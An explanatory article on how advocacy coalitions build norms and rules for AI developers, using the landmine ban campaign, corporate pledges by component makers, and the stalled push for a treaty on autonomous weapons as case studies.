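# How civil society coalitions shape norms and rules for AI developers

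## How advocacy coalitions gain influence

A civil society coalition is a group of independent organisations, often with allies in governments, United Nations bodies or police forces, that campaigns for a shared goal. Such coalitions helped bring about the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines and the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, and they set up many of the hotlines through which people report child abuse images online. Since the 2010s they have also campaigned on artificial intelligence. Some want a treaty on weapons that pick their own targets. Others want to stop police from scanning faces in public, to shut down apps that produce fake nude pictures, or to make chatbots safer for children. They try to influence both AI developers (the companies and groups that train, adapt or release AI models) and the governments that could regulate them.

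Coalitions can change what people expect of a company, although they cannot fine it or pass laws. Scholars call such an expectation a norm, meaning a shared view of how a certain kind of actor should behave, whether or not any law contains it. Norms are important in AI because products tend to reach the public before legislators have written anything about them. A campaign's first win is therefore often a voluntary commitment, a company's public promise that no regulator can enforce as such. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied how groups without formal power get from promises to binding rules, mostly in campaigns aimed at governments.

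### Networks and the boomerang

The standard account is *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. They used the term transnational advocacy network for activists, officials and experts in several countries who share values and exchange information to change policy. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are usually at the centre, but members can also include local movements, foundations, churches, trade unions, journalists, academics, and sympathetic people inside parliaments, ministries and intergovernmental organisations. An official can belong to the network even if the rest of the ministry opposes it.

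The best-known idea in Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* is the boomerang pattern. When a government ignores a local group's demands or silences the group, the group passes its evidence to NGOs abroad. Those NGOs lobby their own governments or an international body, which then press the first government from outside, with aid, trade or diplomatic standing at stake. One of the book's main cases is Argentina under the military junta that took power in 1976. Argentine human rights groups recorded abductions by the security forces, and Amnesty International and others carried the records abroad. The United States cut military aid, and in 1979 the junta let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights inspect the country.

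Keck and Sikkink sorted what networks do into four tactics:

- Information politics means gathering credible facts and getting them quickly to people who can act. Amnesty's files on secret abductions are an example.
- Symbolic politics uses an image, a story or an act that lets a distant audience grasp the matter at once, as when suffragettes chained themselves to fences.
- Leverage politics brings in a stronger party that can impose a cost, as Washington did when it cut the junta's military aid.
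- Accountability politics holds the powerful to their own earlier words. Amnesty built later campaigns on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments had already accepted.

Advocacy coalitions gain influence only partly through persuasion. In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books on the subject, Price (2003) points out that shaming and boycotts are forms of coercion. They penalize the target whether or not anyone there has changed their mind.

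### Why some causes travel and others stall

Keck and Sikkink found that advocacy networks did best on two kinds of issue: the denial of legal equality of opportunity, and bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain led to someone responsible. The second bears more directly on AI. People in very different cultures recognise that injuring a child is wrong, but they are less likely to agree about a harm that needs a long explanation.

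On this account, campaigns against AI-made sexual images of children should move quickly, while campaigns about biased hiring software or disasters that future systems might cause should move slowly. But the causal chain is long even in the easy cases. One company trains an image model, a stranger adapts it, a website hosts the adapted version and a fourth person types the request, and each can blame the next. Much of a coalition's work is therefore framing, which means presenting a problem in a way that emphasizes a particular cause, victim and remedy. One such frame is "safety by design", the demand that companies build safeguards into a product before release rather than wait for harm. It shortens the chain by treating the developer's own choices as the decisive act.

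New demands also do better when campaigners can attach them to a norm that people already accept, which Price calls grafting. A norm against extrajudicial killings emerged quickly once campaigners raised it, because nobody had to reopen the debate about the human rights standards it rested on. But Price sees some merit in the complaint that this research neglects failures, so it is hard to say how many causes with obvious victims and an obvious culprit failed.

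Some causes probably stall inside the advocacy world itself. A few large organisations act as gatekeepers, because funders, journalists and diplomats notice the causes they adopt and few people notice the rest. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, a forum of nine scholars on the state of the field, trace this idea to two political scientists. Clifford Bob stressed credibility, which gives some groups power over others beyond what their budgets and staff provide. Charli Carpenter stressed position, because an organisation connected to many others can set the agenda for all of them. Small groups therefore have a reason to recast their grievances in terms a gatekeeper will like, though they can sometimes succeed without one. In Bolivia, organised working children persuaded policymakers to lower the effective minimum working age, in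 defiance of international treaty standards.

### Five stages of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a headline to a changed product. Keck and Sikkink separated the kinds, and their list, adapted to AI developers, gives a common yardstick for campaigns that otherwise have little in common:

1. Attention: the issue gets onto the agenda of the press, legislators or companies.
2. Declared position: a government or company says publicly that it accepts the aim. Most voluntary commitments belong here.
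3. Changed procedure: an institution alters how it works, for instance by opening a negotiation, creating a reporting channel or testing models before release.
4. Adopted rule: a treaty, statute, regulator's order or enforceable set of platform terms now binds the target.
5. Changed behaviour: developers build, release or withhold products differently in practice, in ways that outsiders can check.

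Campaigns do not always go through these stages in order. A company that fears a lawsuit may change a product years before any rule exists. Reaching a stage also does not prove that the coalition caused the change, which is harder to establish.

A policy can be adopted well before it works in practice. Peace Medie, writing in the forum by Hall and colleagues, compared the special police units that Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire set up after their civil wars to deal with gender-based violence. Pressure from the United Nations was enough to get the units formally created, but they became working institutions faster in Liberia, where women's organisations kept pushing and domestic politics were favourable. Some of those organisations helped train the officers and draft the training manual, work that a coalition leaves to others if it disbands when the law passes.

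### How a norm spreads

The five stages follow one campaign and its target, whereas *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) proposes a norm "life cycle" to describe how a standard spreads through a whole population of states. It begins with emergence, when "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. The paper's example is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If enough governments join, the norm passes a tipping point and a cascade begins. Argument then matters less, and other governments follow because they want to look legitimate and dislike standing apart. The last stage is internalisation, when the norm is so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it.

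Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. It took more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 for twenty states to adopt it. About 48 did so in the twenty years after 1930, including countries where no domestic movement was pressing for it. From this and similar cases, Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that the tipping point comes when roughly a third of all states have adopted a norm, though they acknowledged that nobody had a theory of why. Some states also matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a country that neither makes nor uses landmines was not critical to a landmine ban.

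The one-third figure does not apply to AI. A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, while many others adapt smaller models, and it would mean very little if a third of those others adopted a norm. The idea of a critical adopter applies better. Every frontier developer is critical to a norm about testing the most powerful systems, while the critical developer for a norm against fake nude images may be an obscure one-person business.

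Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish whether a norm exists from whether actors obey it. They treat attempts to justify breaking a norm as evidence that it exists. The United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in Korea, which it would not have had to do without a norm against them. Likewise, a developer would not feel obliged to justify skipping a safety test without a norm in favor of testing.

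### From governments to companies

Most of these theories' cases concern states, but the same mechanisms work on firms. Finnemore and Sikkink briefly mention environmentalists who went directly to McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich boxes. The boomerang pattern can also apply to companies. If a firm ignores people in one country, or their government declines to act, they can take their evidence to a regulator, court or business partner elsewhere that the firm depends on. They are looking for leverage, the power to impose consequences the target cares about, directly or through a stronger ally. Companies have six main pressure points.

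| Pressure point | What the company stands to lose | Who can press on it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Damages, settlements, and secrecy once a court orders disclosure of internal documents | Victims and their families, prosecutors, state attorneys general |
| Market access | The right to sell in a country or to public bodies | Legislators, regulators, government buyers |
| Reputation | Users, advertisers and political goodwill | NGOs, journalists, survivors |
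| Employees | Scarce engineers, and control over what outsiders learn | Staff, unions, whistleblowers |
| Investors | Capital, or capital on good terms | Shareholders, lenders, insurers |
| Chokepoints | Distribution, payment or hosting | App stores, payment processors, model hosts |

A chokepoint is a firm or service that many others depend on, so one decision there can replace many separate enforcement actions. Acting through a chokepoint is often the only way to reach an anonymous developer with no brand, office or assets worth suing for. Coalitions must first persuade the chokepoint firm, usually by appealing to its concern for its reputation. Price reports Keck and Sikkink's finding that campaigns succeed more readily against firms whose products suffer when their reputation does. He asks whether advocacy then works best where people need it least, because the actors who care about their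 standing are rarely the worst offenders. That worry applies fully to AI, where the large laboratories sign pledges and the makers of abusive tools do not.

In a liability lawsuit, a judge can compel even a company that does not care about its reputation. But lawsuits are slow, and they need an identifiable victim whose harm can be traced to the company in a few steps. Employees and investors can act sooner and from inside the company, but they seldom start a campaign and tend to need evidence that others have gathered.

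### What each partner brings

NGOs gather much of that evidence. Price traces their authority to expertise, moral standing, and a claim to speak for the people affected or for the public. Expertise counts most before formal negotiations open, while ideas are still unsettled. Later, governments tend to exclude outsiders from the talks, and an NGO without allies among the officials loses influence over the text. NGOs also disagree about how far to compromise. The disarmament specialist Rebecca Johnson, whose work Price reviews, thinks this can help because street campaigns make decision makers insecure, so they turn to moderate groups for "reasonable" proposals. Price wants failed campaigns compared with successful ones before he accepts that as a general rule.

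Intergovernmental bodies such as UN agencies supply a platform that includes government meetings, expert staff, and procedures for writing rules. Once a rule is written, states can agree on what counts as a violation and coordinate their response. The platform also shapes the norm. For example, according to studies that Finnemore and Sikkink cite, World Bank economists resisted anti-poverty standards because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

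Police and prosecutors bring case files, knowledge of how offenders work, and the power to seize, arrest and charge, all of which the other two partners lack. They also carry weight with legislators who would discount an activist. But they have their own interests, above all in access to data. When the next dispute is about surveillance, the alliance may damage the credibility of an NGO whose authority depends on looking disinterested.

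### What has changed since 1998

Researchers have since criticized the boomerang model, or at least how their colleagues used it, as too narrow. *From Transnational to Transcalar*, an E-International Relations article from the team behind the 2022 book *Beyond the Boomerang*, argues that the literature had reduced networks to NGOs and treated poor countries as asking for help and rich ones as giving it. The article prefers the term "transcalar" for advocacy that moves between levels such as city, nation, region and world, and that need not cross a border or involve an NGO. It describes campaigners as making linked choices about which level to act at, whom to target, whether to work inside institutions or protest outside them, and which partners to work with. In one case, Mayan beekeepers joined local businesses and used the Mexican courts against a multinational corporation. This description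 fits campaigns for a city ordinance on facial recognition much better than the original model does.

*Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes campaigns in which international NGOs, blocked at the international level, seek out local activists to strengthen their case. Audiences presume that these "inverse boomerang" campaigns are as legitimate as ordinary ones, but the inverse campaigns are much less representative of the people they claim to speak for and less accountable to them. AI campaigns run the same risk when staff in Brussels or Washington draft demands before seeking out the people affected.

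In the original norm life cycle model, a norm could spread despite a great power's refusal to accept it. Margarita Petrova, who studied the landmine and cluster munition treaties, argues that a norm cascade can take off because great powers oppose the norm, provided that NGOs and leading states are actively driving the change.

Groups with opposing politics can use the same methods. Hall and colleagues describe illiberal networks that campaign against LGBT rights and "gender ideology" using the same summits, petitions and mailing lists as their opponents. CitizenGo, a right-wing organization modeled on progressive online campaign groups, has 18 million members and works in more than a dozen languages.

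Suparna Chaudhry, another contributor to the forum by Hall and colleagues, counts more than 130 countries that have stepped up repression of NGOs over the past three decades, mostly through laws and paperwork rather than violence. Russia's 2012 law made groups that received foreign money and engaged in political activity register as "foreign agents". India barred 14,500 NGOs from receiving foreign funds between 2014 and 2019. Democracies are less likely than autocracies to cut off foreign funding and more likely to create barriers to political activity. Where such laws apply, a local group that follows the boomerang pattern, seeking foreign allies to put pressure on its own government, may put itself in danger.

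For these reasons, many scholars now pay less attention to the life cycles of norms and more to how opponents contest them. Backlash can undo a norm even after states have accepted it and written it into their laws, and Hall and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell when an advocacy success is final. In AI, the opponents usually include the companies themselves. Industry interference, the effort of a regulated industry to shape, delay or weaken the rules that apply to it, can begin well before a bill reaches a vote and continue long after it becomes law.

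## Landmines: a ban treaty won outside the usual forum

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or pulls its tripwire, sometimes decades after the war has ended. In 1992, six organisations that treated the wounded, cleared minefields or documented abuses founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). They were Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. International law already restricted where and how armies could lay mines, but the founders wanted a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and selling them.

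Governments had mostly treated mines as a matter of military doctrine, but the campaign presented them as a humanitarian disaster. *Exposing the Source* (1997), a Human Rights Watch report on American mine makers, gives the campaign's usual figures. An estimated 110 million mines lay in 68 countries and killed or injured someone every twenty minutes. A mine could cost as little as $3 to buy and $300 to $1,000 to remove. The totals were rough guesses, but nobody disputed that mines kept maiming farmers and children after the fighting stopped.

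### From Vienna to Ottawa

Governments usually negotiated limits on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with a protocol on mines. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. They met in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 to revise the protocol and failed to agree. The version they adopted in Geneva in May 1996 fell far short of a ban. It required armies to use detectable mines and steered them towards "smart" mines, which destroy themselves after a set time. Governments could put off the main changes for up to nine years. The preference for smart mines suited the United States, whose newer mines usually blew themselves up within 48 hours.

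Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the close, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many diplomats by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written. Austria wrote the draft, and Belgium and Norway were among the hosts of the talks that followed. Unusually for an NGO coalition, the ICBL had a seat at the drafting talks.

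The United States preferred another forum. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly passed an American resolution urging a ban treaty "as soon as possible", by 156 votes to none with ten abstentions. A month later the Clinton administration announced that it would seek one in the Conference on Disarmament, a notoriously slow Geneva body that also works by consensus. Human Rights Watch reported that American campaigners called this a way of avoiding rapid progress.

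The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for exceptions, above all for Korea. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not block the text, and it withdrew. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. The campaign's coordinator, Williams, gives the number as 121 in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* and adds that three ratified on the spot. Williams and the ICBL shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty came into force in March 1999.

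### How campaigners moved governments

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price identified four techniques the campaign used: spreading information, building networks, grafting the new norm onto old ones, and making governments justify themselves in public.

The information came from surgeons and deminers, who knew things about mines that defence ministries had not collected. The network also had strong support within government. Senator Patrick Leahy championed a ban in the US Congress, which had already stopped American mine exports in 1992. In April 1996 fifteen retired American officers told President Clinton in a full-page newspaper letter that antipersonnel mines were "not essential". They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Their letter carried more weight than any NGO statement could, because opponents of a ban argued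 mainly that the military needed mines.

Grafting relied on two rules that armies had long accepted, which forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and weapons that cause needless suffering. Campaigners argued that mines break both rules, and Human Rights Watch went further, holding that any use of them was already illegal. Price later explained that he chose the word "grafting" because "framing" suggests that campaigners can present a problem however they like, when the older norm limits what they can attach to it. That norm also gave American officials and manufacturers a counterargument. They said that if mines are objectionable because they cannot distinguish their victims years later, a mine that destroys itself within two days is much less objectionable.

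The fourth technique was to shift the burden of proof. At first, campaigners had to show why armies should give up a common weapon. Once generals and dozens of governments had called mines dispensable, governments that wanted to keep them had to explain publicly why they needed them. By the Oslo talks, the United States was defending particular exceptions rather than mines in general.

*Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists high policy uncertainty, room to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partners as conditions for successful campaigns on security. The landmine campaign had all four, partly because the end of the Cold War had left armies unsure what they would need.

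### What the change of forum cost

In a consensus forum, a reluctant state can weaken the text for everyone, but in the Ottawa process it could only stay away. Governments had to accept the aim of a ban to join, a majority could outvote a minority, and the treaty allows no reservations, which states often use to opt out of single clauses. The process produced a short, clear prohibition within fourteen months of Axworthy's invitation.

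The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms several of these were critical states, since they made or held a large share of the world's mines. The campaign accepted that on a bet that a clear norm would eventually constrain non-members as well. The bet was reasonable for mines, which are cheap, secondary weapons that most armies could give up without waiting for their rivals. It would be a worse one for a weapon that decides wars. Nor did the new treaty release the absent powers from the CCW's weaker rules, so the campaign lost little by leaving. (The CCW is also where governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, under the same consensus rule.)

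### A treaty monitored by campaigners

The treaty gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its minefields, with extensions possible for clearance. Members report on their own progress every year, but no inspectorate checks these reports. So in 1998 the ICBL set up Landmine Monitor, a research network that compares official reports with field data, press accounts and social media, and publishes the results country by country.

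The Monitor has no right of entry and no power to punish, so it relies on embarrassing governments at well-chosen moments. Its researchers presented the 2025 edition in Geneva on the day the treaty's members opened their annual meeting, according to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). That edition names Greece and Ukraine as in violation for missing their stockpile destruction deadlines, which fell in 2008 and 2010. Landmine Monitor (2025) also reported increasing signs that Ukraine was using mines, and evidence from social media that companies and individuals there were making them. Most of the campaign's government allies were supporting Ukraine against Russia at the time, so these findings count against the suspicion that an organisation campaigning for the treaty would go easy on it or its friends.

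### Effects on arsenals, trade and casualties

The change is clearest in stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor, 94 members have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in all. Production has also shrunk. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, but the Monitor now lists only twelve as producers, all of them outside the treaty. Only four of the twelve (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing mines. The best evidence that the norm reached beyond the members is that the United States is not on the list, though it made more than four million mines between 1985 and 1996 and never joined the treaty.

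Trade had also nearly stopped, but in late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had promised never to acquire them. Iran has advertised mines for export.

The treaty's record on mine use is mixed. The Monitor found new use in 2025 by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Armed groups used mines in at least a dozen countries, most of them members of the treaty. These groups do not sign the treaty, although the ICBL also asks them to respect the ban. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make themselves, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type.

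Casualty counts are the most quoted figures and the hardest to interpret. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that the Monitor recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, including at least 1,955 deaths. Some 84 percent of the casualties were civilians. Campaigners in the 1990s spoke of 26,000 victims a year, but that was an estimate, whereas the Monitor counts only recorded cases. Its totals also include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover.

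The Monitor's count is the safer guide to the trend. It fell below 4,000 in 2013 but has since risen to its highest level since 2020. Most of the increase from 2024 came from Syria, where casualties rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as civilians returned home, after the fall of the Assad government, to land the war had already contaminated. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the latest total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That is true of Myanmar, which had the most casualties, 1,891, though fewer than the year before. Neither country is a party to the treaty.

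Clearance is slow even among members. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). In 2014, members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only a handful have finished since. One reason is heavy reliance on a few donors, above all the United States, which froze its funding in 2025, according to Monitor research reported in Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025).

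### The European withdrawals

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave formal notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five had left by early 2026. All are on or near Russia's border, and they cited regional security. Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of antipersonnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, warns of civilian casualties and damage to the wider ban.

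Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. It instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not permit. Membership has fallen from 166 to 162, as five members left and Lebanon joined.

The five states that left followed the legal procedure and gave their reasons. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this is a sign that the norm still exists, but it is a weak one because almost any departure would pass. A harder test is whether states keep a promise when breaking it would be useful. Most members have never faced that test, and five of those that did have left. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. It helped to lead the Ottawa process and hosted the final negotiations, while Finland and Poland became full members only in 2012, fifteen years after the signing.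 This fits the idea that a norm holds best where a government has built part of its reputation on it, though a handful of countries is too few to prove it.

The withdrawals also show a delayed drawback of the change of forum. Petrova is right that a norm can spread against the wishes of great powers, and this one spread to four-fifths of the world's states. But Russia never joined, and after it invaded a neighbour and laid mines there, nearby countries left because Russia was not bound by the treaty.

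### Pressure on component makers

While diplomats negotiated, campaigners in the United States also targeted companies. No American firm made a mine from start to finish. The Pentagon hired a main contractor, which bought parts from many others, and final assembly often took place in government-owned plants. Human Rights Watch traced the suppliers through the Freedom of Information Act, a contracts database and, most usefully, invoices that had become public in a lawsuit over one contractor's mines. It identified 47 companies, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged.

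Human Rights Watch wrote to each of the 47 companies before publishing, asking them to renounce any future part in making mines. The letter warned that the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, the American branch of the coalition, would publicise their names and call on shareholders to act. Seventeen companies agreed to the request, seventeen refused and thirteen never answered in writing.

In July 1996, Motorola became the first company to promise to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for landmines. A 1995 film had shown a Khmer Rouge guerrilla in Cambodia opening a Chinese mine with a Motorola chip inside, and an internal audit had found the company's parts in American mines too. Motorola sent its plants a forty-page manual on the new policy, and several smaller firms copied the wording of its promise almost exactly.

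Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker, did not commit at first. Then Norwegian journalists asked their government, which owned most of the parent company and had banned mine production at home, whether it would let an American subsidiary get around the rules. Dyno Nobel gave its pledge within days. This was the boomerang pattern applied to a firm, with its owner as the stronger ally.

Other companies refused. Alliant Techsystems, which with its subsidiary Accudyne had won nearly $490 million in mine contracts over a decade, said that its self-destructing mines were not the problem and that campaigners should stigmatise governments that broke the law. Vishay, which made ordinary electronic parts, said it could not control what customers did with them and hinted at legal action. General Electric said only that it knew of no current dealings with mine makers, though its subsidiaries had supplied an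 Italian manufacturer with enough plastic and rubber for 1.6 million antipersonnel mines.

Companies that publish general-purpose AI models can reasonably make Vishay's argument, since their products also have many uses and they do not see most of what others build with them. Motorola promised not to *knowingly* supply mine makers. That was better than doing nothing, but a firm can keep such a promise by not asking questions. The pledge also cost companies little. Mines do not seem to have brought significant income to any of the 47, American production had already stopped, and the Pentagon planned no purchases until at least 2004. Multinational Monitor, a magazine that covered the campaign in 1998, explained that the stockpiles were full and that the pledges were meant to prevent future production. An AI developer asked to give up a feature that attracts users would have far more to lose.

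The campaign brought most governments to the last stage of the five-stage scale, changed behaviour, and outsiders can count the destroyed stockpiles. Five governments have since reversed course. Most of the companies that answered the appeal only declared a position. Motorola also changed its procedures, but no mines were on order, so there was no behaviour to check.

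## Autonomous weapons: a large coalition without a treaty

Several veterans of the landmine campaign, including Jody Williams and Human Rights Watch, next took up autonomous weapons, which armies had barely begun to build. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The coalition Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has pressed for a treaty on them since 2013. About a hundred governments now want binding rules, but formal negotiations have not begun.

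### How the issue found a sponsor

The roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 with a physicist and two philosophers. They had expertise but few contacts among diplomats. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who stressed the position of gatekeepers in advocacy networks, followed the issue in *"Lost" Causes* (2014). The established disarmament groups were slow to take it up. The weapons had no victims yet, so campaigners had no surgeons' reports like those behind the landmine campaign, and killer robots sounded like science fiction.

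In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The report called for a pre-emptive ban. According to Carpenter, Human Rights Watch was a gatekeeper whose backing gave the issue a standing that ICRAC could not give it alone. The coalition launched publicly in April 2013 and later grew to 76 organisations in 32 countries, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. American drone strikes were making remote killing controversial in the same years, so Human Rights Watch's backing was probably not the only reason the issue gained support.

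A pre-emptive ban also had a precedent. In 1995 the members of the CCW, the Geneva convention whose consensus rule had frustrated the landmine campaigners, banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war.

### Landmines as a template

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign had modelled itself on the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and that the model fitted badly. Each of those bans concerned a class of object, which a treaty can name and members can count as they destroy their stocks. Autonomy, however, is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a ship's gun, and a software update can remove the operator's role without changing how the weapon looks.

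A Ukrainian raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 shows why autonomous weapons are hard to define. According to *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by coalition member Project Ploughshares, people chose the targets for 117 drones, but once a drone had locked on, its software could finish the attack alone if jamming cut its link. Any treaty would have to settle whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon.

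Rosert and Sauer also doubted the argument that such weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. A mine will never be able to do so, but software may improve until it can. They advised campaigners to rely more on the argument from human dignity, which holds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They also recommended asking for a duty to keep force under human control, which does not depend on defining a category of weapon.

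In 2017, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a protocol by the end of 2019 that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons (*Support grows for new international law on killer robots*). Two years later, a campaign statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019) defined unacceptable weapons as those that do not allow for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British NGO Article 36 had introduced in 2013. Stop Killer Robots now backs a "two-tier" treaty that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest, and it also works on AI systems that help soldiers choose targets.

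This largely answers Rosert and Sauer, because a duty of control can cover any weapon that has the function. But it also makes the rule vaguer, since governments can agree that people must stay in control and still disagree about what control requires. The Pentagon has used its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", since 2012, and it decides what is appropriate.

### Talks under a veto

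Governments in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. The convention's consensus rule lets any one of its 128 parties block a treaty, a mandate to negotiate one, or even a meeting agenda.

Fortune (2021) reported that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the states that opposed any binding restrictions at the CCW's Review Conference in December 2021, and that the parties agreed only to keep talking. Human Rights Watch (2019) had warned that willing states would "move down another path" if the CCW did not negotiate. After the conference, Amnesty International UK called for a process outside the CCW, like those on landmines and cluster munitions.

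The treaty's supporters took a smaller step by going to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The next one, in 2024, led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed as the first international meeting on the subject at the Assembly. The campaign had wanted more from the 2024 resolution, and Stop Killer Robots (2024) argued that some states had weakened it to avoid opening negotiations and to keep formal work in the CCW.

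Meanwhile, the CCW was struggling to function. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that reports on such meetings, noted that it seemed difficult to find a delegation willing to chair the next Review Conference.

Its expert group did adopt a report in September 2026. The group's mandate since 2023, reprinted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, required it to adopt the report by consensus. Its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding. According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply.

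Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which would have helped make "control" testable. It also drops the references to design and development. That cut matters most to companies, because rules that cover only use bind the soldier who deploys a system and not the firm that builds it.

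### Counting the supporters

Support for a treaty grew among governments throughout these years, including European states with large arms industries. In 2025 France, Germany and Italy joined a group that called the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. Published counts of supporting states differ widely because they measure different things. The highest, 163, comes from the General Assembly vote of October 2026, which the Stop Killer Robots campaign reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Others come from Human Rights Watch (2023) and from Jurist, a legal news service that relays the campaign's own tally.

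| Date | States | What the count measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | At least 90 | Had expressed support for a binding instrument | Human Rights Watch |
| May 2025 | More than 120 | Had publicly affirmed the need for a treaty | Stop Killer Robots |
| September 2025 | 42 | Were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft (39 CCW parties and three observers) | Sharing4Good |
| September 2026 | 76 | Supported moving to negotiations (70 of them CCW parties) | Human Rights Watch |
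| October 2026 | 163 | Voted for a General Assembly resolution | Stop Killer Robots |
| November 2026 | 98 | Supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, at the Review Conference | Jurist |

The 163 votes are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, since a government can vote for a resolution without wanting one. The 120 are statements of principle, some from countries outside the CCW. The best guide to decisions inside the convention is the 70 parties that wanted to start negotiating, a narrow majority of the 128.

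Nobody has published an equally careful count of opponents, but the list would be short. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia says that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, Israel, Turkey, Japan and South Korea also resisted binding rules in November 2026 (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The European Union was divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a treaty, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China has supported some kind of ban on and off while its army develops the technology.

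American support for voluntary norms has also weakened. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on the responsible use of military AI, the United States and more than sixty other countries signed a non-binding blueprint. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the blueprint's successor, and the United States refused.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

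UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026, and in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross jointly urged states to "show political courage", as The Irish Times (2026) reported. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a binding treaty.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the EU's right to speak. Delegates spent the week in informal sessions. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A majority instead backed a binding protocol by 2028, and the negotiators spent the last two days weakening it to try to win over Russia and the United States.

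*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of those days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters and the Associated Press also report that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", then for a protocol, then for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning it proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the draft contained neither phrase.

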